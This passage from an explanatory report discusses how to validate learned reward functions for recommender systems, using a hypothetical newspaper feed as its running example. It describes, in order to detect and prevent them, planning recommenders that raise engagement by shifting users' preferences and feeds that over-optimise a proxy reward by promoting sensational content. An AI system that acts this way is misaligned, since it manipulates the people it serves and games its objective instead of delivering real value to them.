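A rise in viewing time, as in MTRec's live test, is also ambiguous, because the videos could be better or merely harder to stop watching. Viewing time can also rise alongside changes that engagement figures don't measure. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) describes a Spotify field experiment in which more personalised recommendations raised engagement but narrowed the range of content each person consumed.

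### Five kinds of validity evidence

Psychologists and teachers also have to measure things they can't observe, such as mathematical ability. Their standard handbook lists five kinds of evidence that a measurement is valid, and Milli and colleagues adapt these to recommenders. The newspaper defines value as readers' judgement on reflection, and could test its reward in the following ways.

Evidence about content shows whether the data cover everything in the definition. A measure of socio-economic status that includes income but ignores wealth, for example, leaves out part of what the term means. The newspaper could ask 200 readers to explain their weekly judgements, then check whether anything in the log could reflect each reason. Suppose many say that an article helped them decide how to vote, or told them nothing new. If the log holds only clicks and reading time, the reward can't represent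 those reasons, and more data of the same kind won't help. The newspaper would have to give readers another way to respond.

Designers can also misread the behaviour they do record. To check for this, the newspaper could replay 30 readers' sessions to them the next day and ask why they opened, finished or left each article. If the reward treats three minutes on a page as a sign of value, but half of the long stays turn out to be unattended phones or readers struggling with a confusing chart, the reward gives long stays the wrong weight.

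Internal structure means the relationships among the parts of a measurement. If the questions in an exam get steadily harder, fewer pupils should answer the later ones correctly. In the newspaper's model, saving an article should be stronger evidence of value than opening it, and exaggerating a headline shouldn't raise the story's score. If it does, the reward is measuring the headline's appeal. The designers should write down these expectations before they fit the model. Otherwise they can keep revising the model until the results look sensible, as happened with the Twitter model.

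A measurement should also correlate more strongly with measurements of the same thing than with measurements of other things. A new test for depression, for example, should correlate with existing depression tests, and less strongly with tests for other disorders. The newspaper can compare its reward with review answers that it didn't use in training, but a positive correlation isn't enough, because predicted clicks may correlate with those answers too. The designers should therefore compare articles with the same predicted click rate. If articles with a higher reward don't get better reviews in that comparison, the reward adds no information about reviews beyond what predicted clicks already provide. The reward would also be suspect if it scored articles by women lower than articles by men that readers judged equally worthwhile.

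The consequences of using a measurement are also evidence about whether it is valid. If a school uses a maths test to sort pupils into classes and the pupils do no better, the school has reason to doubt the test. For a recommender, Milli and colleagues suggest watching for whether more users complain or leave.

Averages can hide such harm. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulated a recommender that maximised engagement. Users who found most content addictive mostly ended up in addictive use, while users who found most of it non-addictive gradually left the platform for healthier activities. Real users may behave differently, but the newspaper should check groups such as heavy late-night readers separately.

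### A live test of value

To test whether the learned reward serves readers better than clicks do, the newspaper could recruit 6,000 readers who agree to answer a few questions and randomly assign them to three groups. The first group gets the existing click ranking, and the second gets a ranking based on the learned reward. The third gets a simpler ranking that predicts review answers directly, since the learned reward isn't worth its complexity if the simpler ranking does as well. Readers stay in the same group throughout and, as in the Twitter audit, don't know which ranking chose their articles.

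The main outcome is whether readers, looking at a summary of their week, say their time in the app was well spent. Judging only individual articles could mislead. Suppose one feed leads a reader to open 20 articles, of which 10 are worthwhile, and another leads her to open five, of which four are. The second has the better success rate, 80% to 50%, but the first gave her more worthwhile articles, along with ten that wasted her time. She is the best judge of which week was better. The newspaper also records well-being, complaints and how many readers leave. It tracks clicks and reading time only to see what the change costs the business, not as evidence of value.

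If half the readers with the click ranking say their time was well spent, the newspaper needs about 1,600 answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 55%. With 2,000 readers in each group, it would still have enough answers if a fifth of them didn't respond. The newspaper should also email the question to people who have stopped using the app. Otherwise, a feed that drove away its unhappiest readers would appear to have improved.

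The newspaper surveys readers two weeks, three months and six months after introducing a new ranking. It treats the six-month answers as the result because people can take that long to adapt. Some tastes take years to change, so a small group of readers should keep the old ranking for longer.

A faster check can catch a bad feed early. Users report stale content too rarely for a comparison between two groups, so *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) instead uses ratings of items sampled every week for four weeks, concentrating on those whose view counts differ most between the groups. The newspaper could have a panel judge the articles that the learned reward promoted or demoted most. If the promoted articles are no better after a month, it should stop the test.

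Before starting, the designers write down what would make them reject the reward. They might reject it if the main outcome has not improved at six months, if well-being is lower, or if late-night readers have a worse result.

### What happens when a feed maximises the reward

A reward can look good on logged articles and fail once a feed maximises it. Suppose the newspaper's log contains 1,000 articles of three kinds:

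| Kind of article | Number | Learned reward | Value to readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 500 | 2 | 2 |
| Useful | 480 | 8 | 8 |
| Sensational | 20 | 10 | 1 |

The reward is exactly right for 98% of the articles, and its correlation with value is 0.91. Suppose the feed draws some candidates at random from the same mixture and shows the one with the highest reward.

| Number of candidates | Average reward of the article shown | Average value of the article shown |
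|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 8.7 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 9.7 | 1.9 |

With five candidates, the reward helps a great deal, because the feed usually finds a useful article and the candidates rarely include a sensational one. With 100 candidates, there is an 87% chance that at least one is sensational, and readers would be better off with an article picked at random. For comparison, X's system starts with about 1,700 candidates. The average reward in the table keeps rising as the number of candidates grows, so a team that watched only the reward would think the feed was steadily improving.

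This problem is called over-optimisation of a proxy, a quantity that stands in for one that is harder to measure. Engagement shows a similar pattern. According to *Ranking by engagement* (2023), the content with the highest predicted engagement very often scores badly on measures of quality, because it includes clickbait, scams and misinformation.

The correlation does not reveal the problem because it counts all logged articles equally, whereas readers see only the top of the ranking. Readers who review the 50 articles with the highest rewards will see all 20 sensational ones, but in a random sample of 50 they will probably see one.

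Once the designers know that the reward is unreliable above 8, they can cap it there and choose at random among the articles that tie. With 100 candidates, the average value then rises from 1.9 to 7.7, because only 4% of the tied articles are sensational.

Writers may also respond to the feed. Suppose they notice what it promotes and write more sensational articles, which grow from 2% to 20% of the supply, with the rest split equally between dull and useful ones. Without the cap, the average value with five candidates falls from 7.1 to 3.2. A test on a few thousand readers probably wouldn't reveal this drop, because writers have little reason to adapt until everyone gets the new feed.

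### Data shaped by earlier recommendations

After launch, the newspaper will want to update the reward with new clicks. But readers mostly click on what the feed shows them, especially near the top. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) calls the resulting distortion algorithmic confounding.

They simulated 100 users who each consumed one item at every step, while ten new items arrived. Users chose the item with the highest value of

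$$n^{-0.8} \times P$$

where $n$ is the item's position in the ranking and $P$ is the part of its utility that the user can foresee. In tenth place, the first factor is only 0.16. An item at the top therefore beats one in tenth place that the user expects to be six times as good. An analyst who ignored position would conclude that the user preferred the top item.

One study compared four common types of recommender with random recommendations and with ideal ones based on users' true utility. It paired similar users and measured their overlap as the number of items both had consumed divided by the number either had consumed. When the recommenders were trained only once, overlap rose slightly above its level under ideal recommendations and then returned to it. When they were retrained repeatedly on the new behaviour, overlap rose further above that level for all four types, without a matching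 gain in utility. Users who got less utility generally had more of this excess overlap.

Evidence from real platforms is more mixed. In the Spotify experiment, individual users consumed a narrower range of content but became less similar to one another in what they consumed. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) found that better recommendations at Netflix shifted viewing from the most popular titles towards moderately popular ones, with little effect on the most niche titles. Confounding can still occur without the homogenisation seen in the simulation. In the Netflix paper's model, a recommendation can make someone choose a title they would otherwise have ranked below another.

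Designers can make the choice model account for a recommendation's effect on what the user chooses. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) does this with Netflix viewing data. Its model gives the recommendation a separate contribution to utility, so that not all of the utility is attributed to the film or show.

Confounding also biases comparisons between methods. Chaney and colleagues warn that held-out data favour recommenders similar to the one running when the data were collected. For example, the MovieLens site recommends films by finding patterns across users' behaviour, so methods that do the same will probably look better on its data. They advise platforms at least to record what the recommender was doing alongside what users did. In a preliminary test, reweighting the logged data increased utility and reduced excess overlap.

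Netflix has built a measurement system on logs of this kind. Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Engagement*, ask how much engagement the company would lose if it removed an item and the recommender substituted its next choice. Part of the system explores by sometimes trying other options, and it records the probability $\pi_0$ of each choice. From these records, the researchers estimate the average result of any policy as

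$$\frac{\sum_j r_j\, m_j / \pi_0(a_j \mid x_j)}{\sum_j m_j / \pi_0(a_j \mid x_j)}$$

Here $r_j$ is the result of showing item $a_j$ in situation $x_j$, and $m_j$ is 1 if the policy would have made the same choice and 0 otherwise. Dividing by $\pi_0$ is the same inverse propensity weighting that TikTok applied to survey answers. To measure what an item adds, the researchers calculate this average for the ordinary policy and subtract the average for a policy that uses its second choice whenever that item would have come first.

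A related estimate for the rows of titles on Netflix's homepage multiplies the effect of a row when it is eligible to appear by the probability that it is eligible. These estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in the effects measured in 11 live tests in which Netflix had removed rows ($R^2 = 0.82$).

That is strong evidence that the method can predict changes in engagement without a new live test. It isn't evidence that the rows were good for viewers, but the same method could use a different outcome, such as whether people judge an item worthwhile. Suppose 60 of every 100 readers open the crime video when it has the top place, and 50 would open the budget explanation in the same place. The video then adds 10 clicks per 100 readers. But if 15 of the 60 judge the video worthwhile and 35 of the 50 would judge the explanation worthwhile, replacing the video with the explanation gives 20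 more of every 100 readers something they consider worthwhile.

### When the feed changes what people want

Watching feud clips for months may make Ana want more of them. A system that plans ahead could then earn more reward by making her easier to please. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes predicting such changes in preference before launch.

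Researchers train a neural network on past recommendations and users' choices. The network estimates a user's present preferences from their history, and an assumed choice model uses that estimate to predict what the user will pick next. To test a new recommender, the researchers let it choose some items, simulate the user's response, add both to the history and repeat.

Designers can measure how well the chosen items suit the user's current preferences, the preferences the user started with, and those the user would have developed under random recommendations. The last set is a rough estimate of how the user's preferences would have changed naturally. If a feed scores well by current preferences but badly by the other two, the designers should investigate.

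The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. The users drifted towards preferences that the feed could easily satisfy. Some preferences also made users' choices more predictable, so a recommender could increase engagement by shifting users towards those preferences.

| Preferences used to score the items | Recommender that looks one step ahead | Recommender that plans ahead | Planning recommender trained on all three scores |
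|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary planning recommender was the most engaging, but the items it recommended had almost no value when judged by users' initial preferences. Training on all three scores reduced engagement and kept users' preferences closer to their initial ones.

A real platform would have to estimate these scores with the learned model. When Carroll and colleagues did this for recommenders that they had also trained inside the learned model, the estimates ranked the recommenders correctly. However, they gave the ordinary planning recommender, which most needed checking, a total of 7.17, more than twice the true total of 3.36. The researchers also designed the simulation so that recommenders would gain by changing users' preferences, so it can't show how often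 real recommenders do this.

The table doesn't show whether the earlier or the later user's preferences should count. Counting only the later Ana's gives a system full credit for turning her into someone who wants nothing but feud clips, while counting only the earlier Ana's costs it credit for introducing her to opera, which she now loves. Carroll and colleagues hedge by adding the three scores with equal weight, which is also a choice about how much each should count.

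A more defensible rule is to accept a change if Ana would have allowed it beforehand and, knowing how it happened, is glad of it afterwards. The newspaper could ask readers before launch which changes they would welcome, then ask again six months later. It should also keep a copy of the original reward and use it to score the new feed.

Tastes can also change in ways that a short test misses. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Knight describes a 2026 model in which people enjoy a style more as they get to know it, then tire of it. Suppose Ana's enjoyment of jazz starts at 2, reaches 8 after 20 tracks and falls to 3 after 100, while her enjoyment of pop stays at 5. A system that tries three jazz tracks will infer that she dislikes jazz. A system that starts observing her after 20 tracks may keep playing jazz until she tires of it.

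In the model, a platform that accounts for familiarity can still go wrong if it plans only weeks ahead and never invests in a new style. It can also go wrong by treating engagement as a fixed quality of the content and ignoring the effect of its own recommendations. Its predictions may then become very accurate, but only because it keeps recommending the same things. *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) reports that such a system eventually stops exploring altogether. It would score very well on held-out data even as its listeners grew bored.

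In Knight's simulations, moderate prediction errors improved listeners' long-term welfare by exposing them to unfamiliar styles and repeating old favourites less often. Larger errors made listeners worse off. Salvador (2026), in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored*, stresses that the model contains no data on real subscribers and notes that a platform could add variety deliberately. The newspaper can check whether readers' judgements of a topic fall as they see more of it. If they do, past exposure should be part of the state.

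### When users know the system is learning

Users may also change their behaviour to influence the system. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) found in a large online survey that people choose content partly to affect what they see later. It models this as a signalling game in which the system commits to a recommendation policy, and users choose from an initial set of items knowing that the system will learn from their choices.

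Suppose Ana likes both chart hits and Portuguese folk music, but expects that playing one hit will fill her feed with hits. She skips every hit in her first week, so a reward function fitted to that week's behaviour wrongly treats hits as something she dislikes. The theory predicts that users will exaggerate how they differ from others, with particular effects on minorities.

A talk summary from Caltech's Linde Institute lists three remedies the researchers propose. A system can use prior information about preferences, tell users that it won't learn from content that everyone likes, or begin with items that are fairly personalised but still likely to please. If the system told Ana it wouldn't learn from hits, she could play them without worrying about their effect on her later recommendations.

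In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested for strategic behaviour with a music player that chose songs at random. Among the 657 participants analysed, those told that the algorithm relied most on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it relied most on listening time. Participants also behaved differently if they expected personal recommendations at the end. Nearly half said they used such strategies on real platforms, and some ignored content they liked so that they wouldn't get too much of it.

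According to *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), strategic behaviour is likely to be limited because users rarely consider the full complexity of the system. But users can act strategically without understanding the whole system, for example by skipping a guilty pleasure to avoid being recommended more like it. In the experiment, a short description of the algorithm was enough to change behaviour. The effect may be smaller outside the laboratory, where platforms seldom tell people which signals matter most.

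*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) shows how a recommender that explores little can learn the majority's tastes and give minority users popular items they don't like. It then studies when users can improve their recommendations by acting together. Because such coordination can help, platforms shouldn't simply try to suppress it.

The newspaper can measure how much readers' strategic behaviour affects its reward by telling a random half of a panel which signals the system uses, then fitting a separate reward to each half. The two halves should have the same tastes on average, so a large difference between the weights of the two rewards would mean that the reward partly reflects what readers believe about the system.

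### Warning signs and responses

Guo and colleagues describe an item whose measured performance dipped suddenly while similar content stayed relatively stable. The cause was a simple fault in how the system assigned positive labels to that item. The table lists this kind of dip and other signs the newspaper should watch for.

| Warning sign | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The average reward rises, but reviews of the top-ranked articles don't improve | The feed is selecting errors in the reward | Restore the previous ranking, then cap or refit the reward using reviews of top-ranked articles |
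| Among articles with equal click rates, the reward doesn't predict reviews | The reward measures engagement | Stop reporting it as value and collect other evidence |
| The feed scores well by the current reward but badly by the original one | Readers' preferences have changed | Compare them with readers who kept the old feed, and ask whether they welcome the change |
| Predictions improve while the range of topics shrinks | The system is producing the behaviour it predicts | Reserve some places for random choices and record their probabilities |
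| Readers' judgements of a topic fall as they see more of it | They are tired of it | Rest the topic and include past exposure in the state |
| Complaints fall while more readers leave | Unhappy readers no longer bother to complain | Survey the people who left |
| The weights change after the newspaper explains how the feed learns | Readers are trying to steer the feed | Give them direct controls and rely less on the signals they use for steering |
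| One article's score drops suddenly while similar articles stay level | The log or the labels contain an error | Check the data before retraining |
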